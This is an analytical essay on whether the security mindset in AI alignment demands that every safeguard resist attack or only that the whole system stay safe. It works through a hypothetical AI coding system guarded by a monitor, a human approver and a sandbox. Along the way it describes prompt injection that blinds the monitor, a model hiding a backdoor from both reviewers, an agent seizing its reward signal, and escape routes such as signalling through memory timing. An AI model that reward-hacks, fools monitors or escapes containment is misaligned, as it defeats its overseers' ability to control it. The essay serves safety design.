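# What the security mindset requires of AI alignment: every safeguard, or the system as a whole

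## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

AI alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the designers. The security mindset is computer-security engineers' habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on. Some alignment researchers hold that a plan for safe advanced AI should be examined in the same way, but they disagree about whether every safeguard must withstand attack or whether safeguards may break as long as the system as a whole stays safe. If a tester fools an AI company's monitoring software, that refutes the company's safety plan under the first standard, but may only be a flaw to fix under the second.

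### From ant farms to AI

The phrase "security mindset" came to alignment from Bruce Schneier's short essay *The Security Mindset* (2008). Schneier, a cryptographer, recalls opening an ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail them to. The friend was surprised that ants came by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. His other example comes from a student on a security course who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. Most owners would enjoy the convenience, but she wondered who else could take the car the same way.

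Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Several readers objected in the comments on his essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, drew a better distinction between unintelligent failures, which engineers mostly study, and failures that somebody causes on purpose, which security professionals study. Unintelligent failures include a flood that softens the soil under a building or lightning that strikes a power line. Cahalan added that these are often orders of magnitude more likely, so in practice it may be better to listen to the engineer.

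Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the security mindset to AI alignment in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Coral divides the mindset into an easier half, "ordinary paranoia", which is imagining attacks and blocking them, and a harder half, which is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. An ordinary paranoid would protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a login against but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the password. The system's safety then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody reads the file.

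Yudkowsky then steps out of character to apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable in all areas. He had once discussed how to stop a growing AI system from improving itself too far overnight, with no human watching. The other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, so that the designer doesn't have to guess how fast it will improve.

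### Why attack differs from accident

Coral's explanation of why security needs its own methods relies on arithmetic. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input per session, or 8,000 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave, only about one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. Testing a billion random inputs a second for 10¹⁸ seconds, more than twice the present age of the universe, would cover 10²⁷ inputs, and the expected number of bad ones among them would be 10⁻²²⁷³. Random testing would almost certainly never find the fault, but someone who understands the program may find it because they don't choose inputs at random.

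*AI safety mindset*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, describes a case in which a search beats odds like these. A builder protects a dangerous action with a 20-character password and proves mathematically that the program only ever answers yes or no. But the program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker who times the answers can find the first character, then the second, and so on. If the password used only lower-case letters, a blind guesser would face 26²⁰ possibilities, about 2 × 10²⁸. The attacker who times the answers has at most 520 cases to tell apart, 26 for each position, though each may need many repeated timings. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the answers and not their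 timing.

Faults of this sort can go unnoticed for years even in very small systems. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, examines protocols in which computers identify one another by exchanging two to five messages. One published protocol had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years, and another, which Needham had co-designed, had one for 17. The title refers to the difficulty of working on a network under an enemy's control, which behaves like a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Most programmers only have to deal with Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by accident.

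Coral argues that optimisation makes the difference, correcting Amber, who had roughly concluded that the enemy does. Selecting for particular outcomes pushes a system into states that its designers never pictured. A hostile person does this, but so does any sufficiently strong search. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter pictured programmers controlling that signal to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing the signal. It would do so without anyone wishing harm, because seizing the signal scores higher on the criterion that Hutter wrote down. The general term is optimisation pressure, which means any process, whether an attacker, a training algorithm or a planning AI, that selects for inputs or states on which some part of the system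 fails.

One comment under the Arbital entry accepts only part of this. The commenter finds it defensible to assume that a maximiser may maximise very well, but much more speculative to assume that training a system to do anything impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence, and finds little real argument for the second assumption in the entry. That complaint seems fair, but the point about selection needs only the first assumption. Whether a trained model might itself become an attacker is a separate question, and the answer affects which attacks a designer has to plan for.

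### A running example

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write changes to the software on its servers. Five components do this work or guard it. A component is any part of a safety design that can fail separately.

The trained model writes the changes. Before deployment, a reward model (a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer) scored its attempts, and training adjusted the model towards whatever scored well. A monitor, which may be an AI, reads each change and can block it. A human approver also reads each change and accepts or refuses it. All this happens inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to let out only changes that the approver has accepted and the monitor has not blocked. The property the company wants to protect is that no change giving outsiders control of the servers goes live.

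Optimisation pressure is present here even before any outsider is involved. If the reward model overrates code with long, confident comments, training will tend to produce such comments, which the approver will then have to read.

Asking whether the arrangement is secure requires a threat model, which states who or what may attack, with what abilities and access, and what the designers must protect. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* counts anyone who intentionally breaks into systems as an adversary, from blackmailers to testers employed by the organisation, and requires defences to hold against people with physical access as well as a teenager at a distant computer. Alignment researchers need a broader definition because a training algorithm has no intentions.

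The same design can pass under one threat model and fail under another. Anderson and Bond, in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, describe a dispute over the protocol that Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 for handing out encryption keys. The protocol assured only one of the two parties that the key was fresh, which critics treated as a flaw. But the inventors had claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders, and under that threat model the flaw did not necessarily amount to an attack.

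### Three readings of the standard

Let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and let P be the property to protect. Requiring a safety plan to withstand attack can then mean at least three things.

1. Every component does its job under every attack in A.
2. P holds under every attack in A.
3. There is a set L of components whose working is enough for P, and every component in L does its job under every attack in A. Components outside L may fail.

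All three readings contain the words "every attack", but they differ over what has to survive. Those words make the readings harder to meet than an ordinary engineering requirement. According to the Arbital entry, a bridge builder looks for one design that stands up, while a security designer looks for one that withstands every attack the opponent can think of. Failed attacks are therefore evidence that the design is secure, but they never quite prove it.

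The first reading reflects the familiar slogan that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. UC Berkeley's *security principles*, a set of course notes, applies the slogan to security with the example of an attacker who won't pick an expensive lock on a screen door when he can rip out the screen. Every link in a chain has to hold, but the company's monitor and approver don't form a chain, because either can stop a bad change without the other.

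The second reading can be true where the first is false. Suppose A contains only attacks in which an outsider plants text in the files the monitor reads, causing the monitor to pass a change it should block. The approver reads the change, sees what it does and refuses it, and the sandbox contains it. P holds under every attack in A, so the company's plan succeeds on the second reading, but it fails on the first because the monitor failed.

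The reverse case, in which every component works but the system still fails, is easier to overlook. Suppose the outsider can only send in requests for changes. The first request asks for a feature that runs any commands in a certain settings file. The second asks for a web page where customers can edit that file. Suppose also that the monitor's job is to block any change that is dangerous by itself, and the approver's job is to refuse any change that is dangerous by itself or doesn't match its request. The trained model writes both changes correctly, the monitor and the approver judge each one correctly, and the sandbox releases only what they have passed. The reward model also did its job during training. Together, the two changes let any customer run commands on the servers.

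Anderson and Bond describe a real case of this in the tamper-resistant processors that banks use for card PINs. Such a processor computes a PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret key, and gives out the result only in encrypted form. A second function encrypts communication keys for cash machines. Each function is harmless alone. But the processor doesn't distinguish the two kinds of secret key, so an attacker can submit an account number, claim that it is a communication key, and have it encrypted under the PIN key. The result is the value from which the bank derives the PIN. A safety engineer with nearly 40 years in the field writes in Communications of the ACM that even in systems with no attacker, an accident does not require any component to fail, and a component can fail without causing a hazard. For example, the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe there, but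 when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, that rocket exploded.

In the two-request case, perhaps the components' jobs were badly specified, and the monitor should have compared each change with earlier ones. That would be a mistake in the design, and hardening the components as specified would not have removed it. The Communications of the ACM column traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements of this kind. Expanding each component's job to include keeping P true does not help either, because the first reading would then imply the second by definition, and nobody could check the first by examining components one at a time.

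The third reading implies the second, because if the components in L hold, and their holding is enough for P, then P holds. The second does not imply the third. Suppose that some attacks fool the monitor and others fool the approver, but none fools both, so P holds under every one of them. Neither the monitor nor the approver withstands all of A, so if the sandbox alone is not enough for P, no fixed set L exists. A designer who relies on the monitor and approver together must know that they never fail on the same attack.

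### Load-bearing components

What belongs in L depends on the safety argument, the written reasoning and evidence for believing a system safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses the formal version, a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* gives a rule for such arguments. If a critic predicts that X will go wrong, and the planner answers that X will be fine because of Y and Z, the planner should mark Y and Z as load-bearing, since others may want to dispute them. By extension, a component is load-bearing if its failure under attack would by itself make the safety argument fail.

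Two companies with identical machinery can therefore have different load-bearing components. If the first argues that the approver and the sandbox suffice, its approver is load-bearing, even though the monitor might catch what the approver misses. If the second argues that at least one of the approver and the monitor will always hold, neither of them is load-bearing for it, though the sandbox still is.

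The set L also changes with A. Against an outsider who can only blind the monitor, the approver and the sandbox make up a sufficient L. If the outsider can instead wear down the approver, say by filing hundreds of requests a day, but cannot affect the monitor, then the monitor and the sandbox must hold. If the outsider can do both, the company has to rely on the trained model and argue that it will never write a harmful change, whatever anyone asks or plants in its files. (Yudkowsky would start there, with an AI that does not want to do harm as the main defence and the other parts as fallbacks.) Against the pair of innocent-looking requests, no L exists until someone rewrites the job descriptions.

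The largest change comes when A includes the trained model. Suppose errors in the reward model have left the trained model inclined to get harmful changes through. The sandbox, which previously only had to enforce a rule, must now withstand attacks from the model running inside it. The monitor and the approver both read text the model wrote, so one well-made change may fool both. The reward model played no part in the earlier cases because it was used only in training. Now, any argument that the trained model is safe because it trained on good scores depends on the reward model. The company must also specify what the trained model can do before it can decide which attacks belong in A.

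## The view that every flaw must be fixed

On the strictest reading, every component must do its job under every attack. Coral, the security professional in Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), comes closest to stating this view. Amber, who has invested in a company whose drones will trade goods in countries with poor markets, imagines that securing such a system takes little extra time, like spending a couple of days adding a password prompt to an operating system that lets anyone in. Coral answers, "You have to build all of it robustly!" She says the builders must harden every part an attacker can reach, then every part those parts interact with, and so on.

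Coral admits that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code or hold that many assumptions in their heads. She expects the secure version of a novel project to take at least two years longer than a careless one, or 50% longer, whichever is less, and she calls even that a very optimistic minimum. In practice, her rule limits a system's size as well as setting a standard for its quality, because developers who have to harden every part need to keep the number of parts small.

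### Crashes, bounced emails and lined-up planets

The best argument for such severity comes from faults that looked harmless. According to Arbital, OpenBSD's developers treat any bug that crashes the system as a security flaw, however exotic the input that triggers it. A mistake that causes a crash, which most users would call a nuisance, can also let an attacker take control of the program. One example is the buffer overflow, which Amber lists among the edge cases that her company's head finds silly. It can happen when a program sets aside a fixed space in memory for some text and the programmer forgets to check that the text fits. Text that is too long by accident overwrites whatever lies next to that space and will probably crash the program. An attacker can choose the extra text so that it overwrites the address of the instruction the program should go to next, which makes the program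 run code that does what the attacker wants.

Another example, which MIRI's first dialogue quotes from the blog Freedom to Tinker, involves no programming error. Companies that didn't want replies to their automatic emails gave the sender's address as donotreply@donotreply.com, although they didn't own donotreply.com. Somebody registered it and began to receive everything sent there. That included notices of failed delivery, some of which contained the original emails. Some of these emails included bank statements, and others had details of military bases in Iraq.

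The companies must have thought mail to that address was a harmless failure. They could have avoided the trouble by thinking carefully about what might end up there, or by refusing on principle to use an address they didn't control. The blog recommends the second because it also protects people who would never have thought of the delivery notices.

The third example, which involves no attacker, is a hypothetical NASA space probe whose operating system will crash if the seven other planets line up perfectly. Nobody expects that to happen during the mission, but Arbital says the engineers would fix the fault anyway, because the probe has to work the first time and code that can crash shows that the design is broken. The entry concedes that systems built to this standard still fail sometimes.

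### A fortress that leaks its password

The 20-character password that leaks through response times comes from a longer story in Arbital about a builder who takes the strict standard very seriously. Besides proving a result about the program's answers, he has examined the chip's transistors under a microscope to rule out hidden ones. The machine stands in a fortress, in a room with 12 separate keys, and blows up if anyone comes through the walls. It has its own generator, so nobody can tamper with it through the power supply, and only a network cable leads out. The one person who knows the password has bodyguards day and night.

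Even if all of this works, the program still stops at the first wrong character. Its reply to a guess whose first *k* characters are right therefore takes about *a* + *bk*, where *a* is a fixed overhead and *b* is the time needed to compare one character. An attacker at the other end of the cable only has to detect differences of size *b*.

The builder objects that delays on the internet would hide such a small difference. The cryptographer answers that an attacker can send a million guesses and look for a statistical pattern. The builder set no limit on how fast anyone may guess. If the delays are independent, averaging *n* timings divides the random error by √*n*. For delays that vary by a millisecond, a million timings would therefore reduce the uncertainty to about a microsecond. If *b* is smaller than that, the attacker needs more timings or a slower machine, and the cryptographer suggests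 overloading the machine to slow its replies.

Such attacks have worked on real systems. Arbital mentions one from 2003 on web servers that used SSL encryption, and an older one on Unix machines, which ran a slow password check only when the login name existed. An attacker could therefore tell from a quick refusal that the name was wrong.

It is hard to say which of the builder's components failed, because the walls held, the chip ran as advertised and the program did everything the builder had proved about it. The builder was wrong to believe that an outsider learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. One could still blame the program, and the cryptographer would repair it by making it take equally long over every wrong guess. But the builder would not have discovered the need for this by strengthening the parts he had. The cryptographer compares the fortress to a hundred-metre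 gate in the middle of a desert, which an intruder can walk around however high it is. The story is therefore a poor argument for hardening parts one by one, because the builder had already done that.

### Two reasons to fix a harmless flaw

A flaw that hurts nobody may still matter because an attacker could use it, perhaps together with other flaws. It may also matter because it shows that the designers are wrong about how their system works. Both reasons often apply to the same flaw, but they call for different repairs.

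Take the company whose AI system writes changes to its server software. Suppose its monitor crashes whenever a change contains a very large file, and restarts a second later. The sandbox releases any change that the approver has accepted and the monitor has not blocked, and a crashed monitor blocks nothing. An engineer who thinks about attackers will see that a large file can blind the monitor, and will try to build one that never crashes. An engineer who thinks about the design will notice that the company believed the monitor had read every released change, and that this was false. She can alter the sandbox so that it releases only what the monitor has positively passed. The monitor may go on crashing, but now a crash holds a change back instead of letting it through. (Coral gives similar advice about AI in MIRI's dialogue: the system should wait for its operator to say yes, and not count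 on the operator to say no in time.)

The only reason to make every part unbreakable is that an attacker might exploit a flaw, and even then a different repair may be enough. If the worry is that the designers misunderstand the system, they have to explain every surprise, and they may respond by changing the system around the part that surprised them.

The texts give both reasons but weight them differently. The blog warns that a clever adversary can combine harmless failures until they become dangerous. Coral, discussing the same story, says that someone with the security mindset "thinks in assumptions rather than adversaries". She doesn't know where bounced email goes and doesn't want to study it. She would rather make it irrelevant, for instance by leaving the original message out of the delivery notice. For OpenBSD, Arbital gives both reasons, since a crash shows that the code strays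 outside its intended bounds and an attacker might exploit that. The space probe has no attacker, so the only concern is the broken design. For AI, the entry separates the two reasons. It says security engineers fear a small flaw because it may combine with other attacks, while alignment researchers should fear an odd case because "it reveals that we're using the wrong algorithm", which a powerful optimiser may expose in a way nobody foresaw.

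On balance, these texts support explaining every surprise much more strongly than they support requiring unbreakable parts. The main exception is Coral's demand that all of a system be built robustly, though she is talking about software that faces attackers.

Some repairs technically meet the demand to fix every flaw but leave the system as weak as before. elspood's *Security Mindset*, a list of lessons from more than 20 years of attacking and defending software, describes an organisation that elspood tested every year. Each year elspood found the same hole, a form field that let an attacker plant a script for other people's browsers to run. The staff kept adding filters to catch the attack text from the latest report, so elspood wrote new text that the filters missed. They should have encoded the page's output so that browsers would treat anything a visitor typed as text, not instructions.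 elspood still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the software industry needed many examples before people understood what the right repair was.

To collect such examples early, elspood asked development teams to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as a customer who orders 2⁶⁴ + 1 items or who tries to pay minus $100. The best repairs made a whole class of mistake impossible. Buffer overflows disappeared from web applications once developers no longer had direct access to memory. But elspood found such repairs for only about 80% of web vulnerabilities, and doubts that the method would be acceptable in most AI research, because it takes abilities away from developers.

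Arbital applies the space-probe standard to AI through its Omni Test. An AI fails the test if it would hurt people when it knew everything and could do anything. Arbital counts this as a bug even if the AI is far too weak to do any harm, because the programmers chose the algorithm and had no reason to choose one that hurts people. But the argument about the probe depends on the engineers controlling its code, and they only partly control a trained model. People write the training algorithm, but training produces the behaviour, and an engineer who sees a strange answer usually has no faulty line to correct. Explaining every surprise may therefore be harder for a neural network than for an operating system.

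*Security Mindset*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, holds that a secure system needs a positive argument for its security that rests on as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain. This suggests a way to limit the work of fixing flaws. Once someone has written the argument down, a surprise is urgent if it contradicts one of the assumptions, and other surprises can wait.

### Critics who read it as a demand on every part

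Coral's wording suggests the component-wise reading, and a commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* criticizes it on that basis. The commenter calls her comparison with OpenBSD "flat out wrong" and points to Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines (simulated computers inside the real one), kept apart by a program called the hypervisor. If an intruder takes over the machine that opens email attachments, the one that handles banking should stay safe. The commenter argues that the designers no longer need a perfect operating system, and that "now to a first approximation you need a 100% correct hypervisor". Security engineers call the parts that must work for the system to be secure the "trusted computing base", and Qubes keeps it small.

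Others in the thread defended Coral, or at least the spirit of her argument. One pointed out that a secure hypervisor doesn't make a secure system. Another admired Qubes but called it a mitigation rather than a solution, because timing leaks can cross between virtual machines and isolation doesn't help when the flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data. The same commenter thought Qubes supported Coral's view in one respect, since its designers chose to put isolation ahead of speed and convenience before they wrote any code. The critic accepted that truly secure software needs security as a goal from the beginning. In a further reply, a commenter said that dividing a system into trusted and untrusted parts sounded like ordinary research practice at MIRI.

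The critic seems right about the sentence and the defenders right about the practice. Taken literally, Coral's rule covers every program an attacker can reach, and Qubes lets some of those programs fail. But her rule spreads from part to part through their interactions, and isolation works by cutting interactions, so a designer who took the rule seriously would have good reason to build something like Qubes. A remark elsewhere in the same thread resists the component-wise reading from the other side: an AGI has no "friendly part", just as an operating system has no "secure part", because both properties lie deep in the architecture. (Quintin Pope, another critic, doubts that alignment resembles computer security closely enough for either side's examples to settle much.)

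Nearly all existing software would also fail the literal rule. elspood guesses that if someone offered a million dollars for flaws, at most a few non-trivial programs could go a year without a payout. Anyone who requires unbreakable parts must either build almost nothing or find a way to tolerate parts that break.

### Which flaws come first

One commenter on the Arbital entry grants that the security mindset finds real problems, but asks what other work is neglected to address them. Some failures of existing approaches look like deal-breakers, such as making AI systems 100 times as expensive to run or working only if AI development takes an unlikely course. Others are "clearly troubling when looked at through the security mindset". The commenter works mostly on the deal-breakers and sees MIRI's researchers as more interested in the other kind. The commenter says the choice is between "failing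 because of X", a deal-breaker, and "failing because of Y", a problem of the other kind, rather than between extra effort and failure, as in the usual defense of security work. Anyone who wants to put Y first must therefore show that the plan is doomed unless someone deals with Y, or that Y is much more likely to cause failure or easier to fix.

The disagreement over which flaws to fix first depends on how likely strong optimisation is to find exotic faults, and how soon such optimisation arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan fails if either of two independent flaws strikes, a cost problem with a probability of 50% or an exotic fault with a probability of 5%. The plan then succeeds 47.5% of the time. Removing the cost problem raises that to 95%, while removing the exotic fault raises it only to 50%. But if a powerful optimiser would find the exotic fault 99% of the time, the plan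 succeeds only 0.5% of the time. Removing the cost problem then raises that to 1%, while removing the exotic fault raises it to 50%. The commenter thinks that attempts to put exotic faults first mostly rely on claims about fast AI progress, and finds those claims "pretty implausible".

Coral would probably choose the 99%. She puts the odds against the drone company at 1,000,000 to 1, and argues that advice that made success five times as likely would still leave them at 200,000 to 1. If a plan has many nearly fatal flaws, fixing a few achieves almost nothing, which is perhaps the best argument for insisting that every flaw be fixed. But that argument depends on the odds, and the commenter who brought up Qubes asked whether Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once.

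The Arbital commenter proposes to stay "relatively unconservative" for now and to move towards the security mindset once researchers can see which approaches might work at all. The commenter guesses that this would have suited early cryptography too. In the later dialogue, Coral replies to a roughly similar plan from Amber, whose company means to think about security after it has a prototype and a small pilot market, since it can't yet know what it will be securing. Coral accepts that much of the work can come later, but she wants a written plan now, even one that turns out wrong, because it shows which assumptions to test first and because nobody can add robustness to finished software.

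The critic in that thread offers PayPal as a counterexample. It didn't know at first that it would have to deal with fraud, and it succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. But PayPal could learn from its losses. elspood expects that alignment researchers won't have many real failures to study, because the first serious one has a high chance of killing everybody. Even so, Coral's reply doesn't fully address the Arbital comment, which is about the order in which to examine research ideas before anyone builds on them. I think most security engineers would concede that the commenter has the better argument for early research, but that argument weakens once companies start deploying systems based on those ideas.

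The other objection about resources comes from a commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who once worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy. The commenter believes identity thieves already know most people's credit-card details, yet few people lose much because banks can reimburse them. Fraud costs the banks a tiny fraction of their yearly spending. A hundredfold increase would ruin them, but the banks think that unlikely, so they buy some precautions and skip the elaborate ones that security experts recommend. The commenter concludes that a standard "where any vulnerability should be treated as dangerous" may suit the design of one piece of software, but not how a large organisation or an industry divides its resources.

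Somebody replied that many small holes are a reason to distrust one's own estimate of how large they might grow. They would look for the worst known cases to set some bounds, and would take little comfort from unworried peers who had no direct incentive to worry. elspood describes such a case. TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. elspood complains that customers and other victims often bear the harm from a breach. A company that spends little on security may therefore judge its own risk correctly and still do a great deal of damage.

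The strict texts also make exceptions for low stakes. Arbital says the makers of a word processor can wait for complaints before fixing an exotic bug, if nobody uses the program for critical work or private data. Coral says much the same about products that stay offline, handle no money and can't injure anyone. She also asks Amber whether the drones carry only a little of the company's cash, whether the company could repay every customer if it lost a whole day's goods, and whether anyone checks paper receipts daily. Card fraud, as the consultant describes it, would pass at least the first two of these tests, so Coral and the consultant may not disagree about banks.

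Amber's company fails all three. The company with the AI-written software could likewise ask how much damage a bad change could do before someone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. If the change gives outsiders control of the servers, they may be able to delete the records the company needs to answer either question.

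## The view that one main defence must be sound and the rest are fallbacks

Yudkowsky's fuller account of the standard is milder than Coral's demand to build everything robustly. In MIRI's first dialogue, Amber asks whether more lines of defence would improve security. Coral partly agrees. She wants "a primary line of defense that is supposed to just work and be unassailable", and thinks it can be wise to put others behind it, so long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more targets. On this view, a small, fixed set of components, ideally a single main defence, must withstand every attack in the threat model. The rest are fallbacks, and the plan survives if they fail.

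Coral wants fallbacks because even an "unassailable" wall may fall, and she says that nobody with the security mindset ever relaxes about the reasoning behind a system. She rejects a plan made only of weak fences, each of which might work. She also sees some merit in arguments of the form "the system is safe if either A or B holds", and she would rather rely on two true assumptions than on one false one.

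### Seven keys and twenty codes

Amber planned to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks why she doesn't encrypt the key too, hide the second key, and carry on until there are seven. Amber feels this is silly but can't say why. Coral explains that someone who has read both the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other keys the same way. Each hiding place also needs its own special code, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

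In Amber's design, the computer checks a login by recovering the stored password, so it must be able to use all the keys, however many there are. An attacker may therefore be able to trick it into recovering passwords for them. A one-way hash removes this ability, because the computer can check a login without recovering the stored password. The safety argument still depends on nobody being able to reverse the hash, but cryptographers can study that question without knowing anything about this particular computer.

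Coral then restores the fallbacks. She would still stop people from reading the file, in case the hash is secretly broken and because nobody needs to read it. She would also "salt" the hash, mixing different random text into each password before scrambling it, in case a user has chosen a weak password and an attacker gets the file anyway. Amber's plan also protected the file, but it had no fallback if that protection failed.

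Coral's other example is an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, believing that they can't all be breakable. She predicts that the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, would hand the result to an intern, who would crack it in an afternoon. She doesn't say which codes the amateur used, but she does describe one that complete beginners tend to invent, called Fast XOR. It repeats a password along the whole length of the message and combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If *m* is the message and *k*₁ the repeated password, the result is *m* ⊕ *k*₁. Encrypting that with a second password of the same length gives

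(*m* ⊕ *k*₁) ⊕ *k*₂ = *m* ⊕ (*k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂),

which is the same as encrypting once with the single key *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂. Twenty passes with eight-letter passwords are therefore no stronger than one pass with an eight-character key. Anyone who can guess eight characters in a row, such as the opening of a standard letter, can combine them with the encrypted text and read off that key.

Twenty different codes would rarely collapse so neatly, but the same person designed them all, and whatever he doesn't know about code-breaking probably weakens every one. The protection from a stack of weak defences depends on how often they fail together.

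### What the password has to withstand

To find out what a defence depends on, Coral suggests writing down the reasons for trusting it as plain facts, without words like "enough" or "too hard" that assume the desired result. Amber's first attempt, that the login system keeps attackers out, only restates what she hopes for. Coral instead states that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. In the simplest case, 50 bits means 2⁵⁰ equally likely passwords. She then breaks the limit on guesses into three further beliefs: that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and that he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

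An attacker who makes one guess a second on each of 300,000 connections makes about 780 billion guesses in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). A 50-bit password has about 1.1 quadrillion possible values, so the attacker has about a 0.07% chance of guessing it. With a 40-bit password, the chance would be about 71%.

If he steals the file of hashes, he can scramble guesses on his own computers and compare them with the file, so the login system no longer slows him down. At an assumed 10¹² guesses a second, he tries all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in about 19 minutes. Salting forces him to start again for each account, so 1,000 accounts would take him 13 days, but it doesn't slow an attack on a single account. Each password would need about 72 bits to bring his chance of success over a month back down to 0.07%. Alternatively, the designers could choose a hash that takes about three million times as long to compute.

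The one-second delay was essential against the attacker who guessed through the login page, but it is useless against the thief who stole the file. The hash adds protection only once somebody has read the file. The password matters in both cases, but after the theft it has to withstand over three million times as many guesses in a month.

Coral gives 50 bits only to illustrate how to state an assumption, and she doesn't claim that such passwords would survive a theft. Still, with 50-bit passwords and an attacker this fast, the system is safe only while nobody reads the file. Coral calls the protection of the file her second line of defence, but here the system's safety would depend on it. A designer can't make something the main defence just by calling it that. A designer can check for this mistake by removing every fallback from the safety argument and seeing whether the conclusion still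 follows.

### An AI that doesn't look for a way out

For AI, the counterpart of the hash is the rule in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* that an AGI and its operators should, by design, never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, rather than how to guard the switch with guns. If the AI isn't ready to use the internet, they should first try to build one that would do nothing there even with access. They may still leave it unconnected, but only as a fallback.

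The argument for this rule treats an AI as a search for strategies. If the AI would look for a way onto the internet and the designers only block the routes, their plan is for the search to run and find nothing. They would have to think of every kind of route the search might cover. Arbital's example is an AI that sends mobile-phone signals by controlling the timing of its memory accesses, though the entry acknowledges that people could have foreseen any route they can write down. If the AI never runs the search, the designers don't have to anticipate every route. Amber's seven keys had the same weakness as blocking routes, because they guarded the computer's unnecessary ability to recover passwords.

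Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways of preventing harm. Suppose somebody connects an AI to the internet by mistake. A directed AI uses the connection well, because it wants to do good and understands well enough which actions turn out badly. A limited AI does nothing with it, because its programmers haven't yet approved the internet as something for it to think about. Designers who oppose an AI try to stop it from succeeding at something it wants to do, so they might keep it off the network and put its processors in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

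Directing and limiting can each serve as the main defence, because with either one the AI never runs the harmful search. Opposing the AI is only a fallback. For example, an AI with a shutdown button should either want the button to work or not think about it at all. The operators can then add a lever that cuts off the electricity, which might help if the AI fails to shut down, but they shouldn't rely on it.

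Arbital compares these fallbacks to the concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but no operator plans to allow a meltdown because the shell is there. AI developers should likewise design a system as if it had no air gap (physical separation from any network), and then add the gap anyway. If the AI does try to escape, Arbital says the developers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

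A fallback therefore also gives a warning. Suppose the company whose AI writes its server software finds that the monitor has blocked a change in which the model deliberately hid a way in for outsiders. The servers are unharmed, but if the company was relying on the model not to want this, its safety argument has failed, and it should stop using the model until it understands why.

### Less from the sandbox, more from the model

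This view sets a lower standard for that company's sandbox, monitor and approver. A tester who breaks out of the sandbox has found something to repair but hasn't refuted the plan, because the plan doesn't rely on the sandbox. But the company must show that the trained model will never write a change that gives outsiders control.

Harmless motives aren't enough to make a model a sound main defence. If an outsider requests two changes that look innocent and are dangerous only together, a model that means no harm could write both without noticing. Arbital's definition of a directed AI partly covers this case, because it requires the AI to understand consequences as well as have good intentions. The company also has to explain why scores from an imperfect reward model should have produced the right motives. It can no longer answer that the sandbox will catch the exceptions, because on this view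 the sandbox is only a fallback.

The AI's attitude to the fallbacks matters too. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky contrasts a box made of 12 Faraday cages and 15 metres of concrete with an agent that only cares about things inside the box. An AI might go further and want its safeguards, so that it would report or repair a damaged off-switch. But it might also act on its own idea of what a safeguard is for. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds a superintelligence outside the box to make extra sure the original stays inside.

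In practice, he prefers an AI that leaves the safeguards alone. Many of them come into use only after something else has gone wrong, perhaps unnoticed, and that is a bad time to depend on the AI having exactly the right enthusiasm for them. He makes an exception for an AI that rewrites its own code or builds other AIs, because if it is indifferent to a safeguard in the code, it will tend to leave it out of the next version.

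This view puts much of the difficulty into getting an AI's motives right, as a discussion under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a forum post about AI and security, shows. One commenter explains that Yudkowsky sees most of the problem as how to avoid building powerful AIs that work against their makers. By this account, he doesn't assume that the effort will succeed, nor does he treat such AIs as inevitable and ask how to manage them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, shares the aim but worries that a design that stays safe however fast AI improves would take much more time and effort than one that assumes gradual progress. He considers it an empirical question whether anyone has that time.

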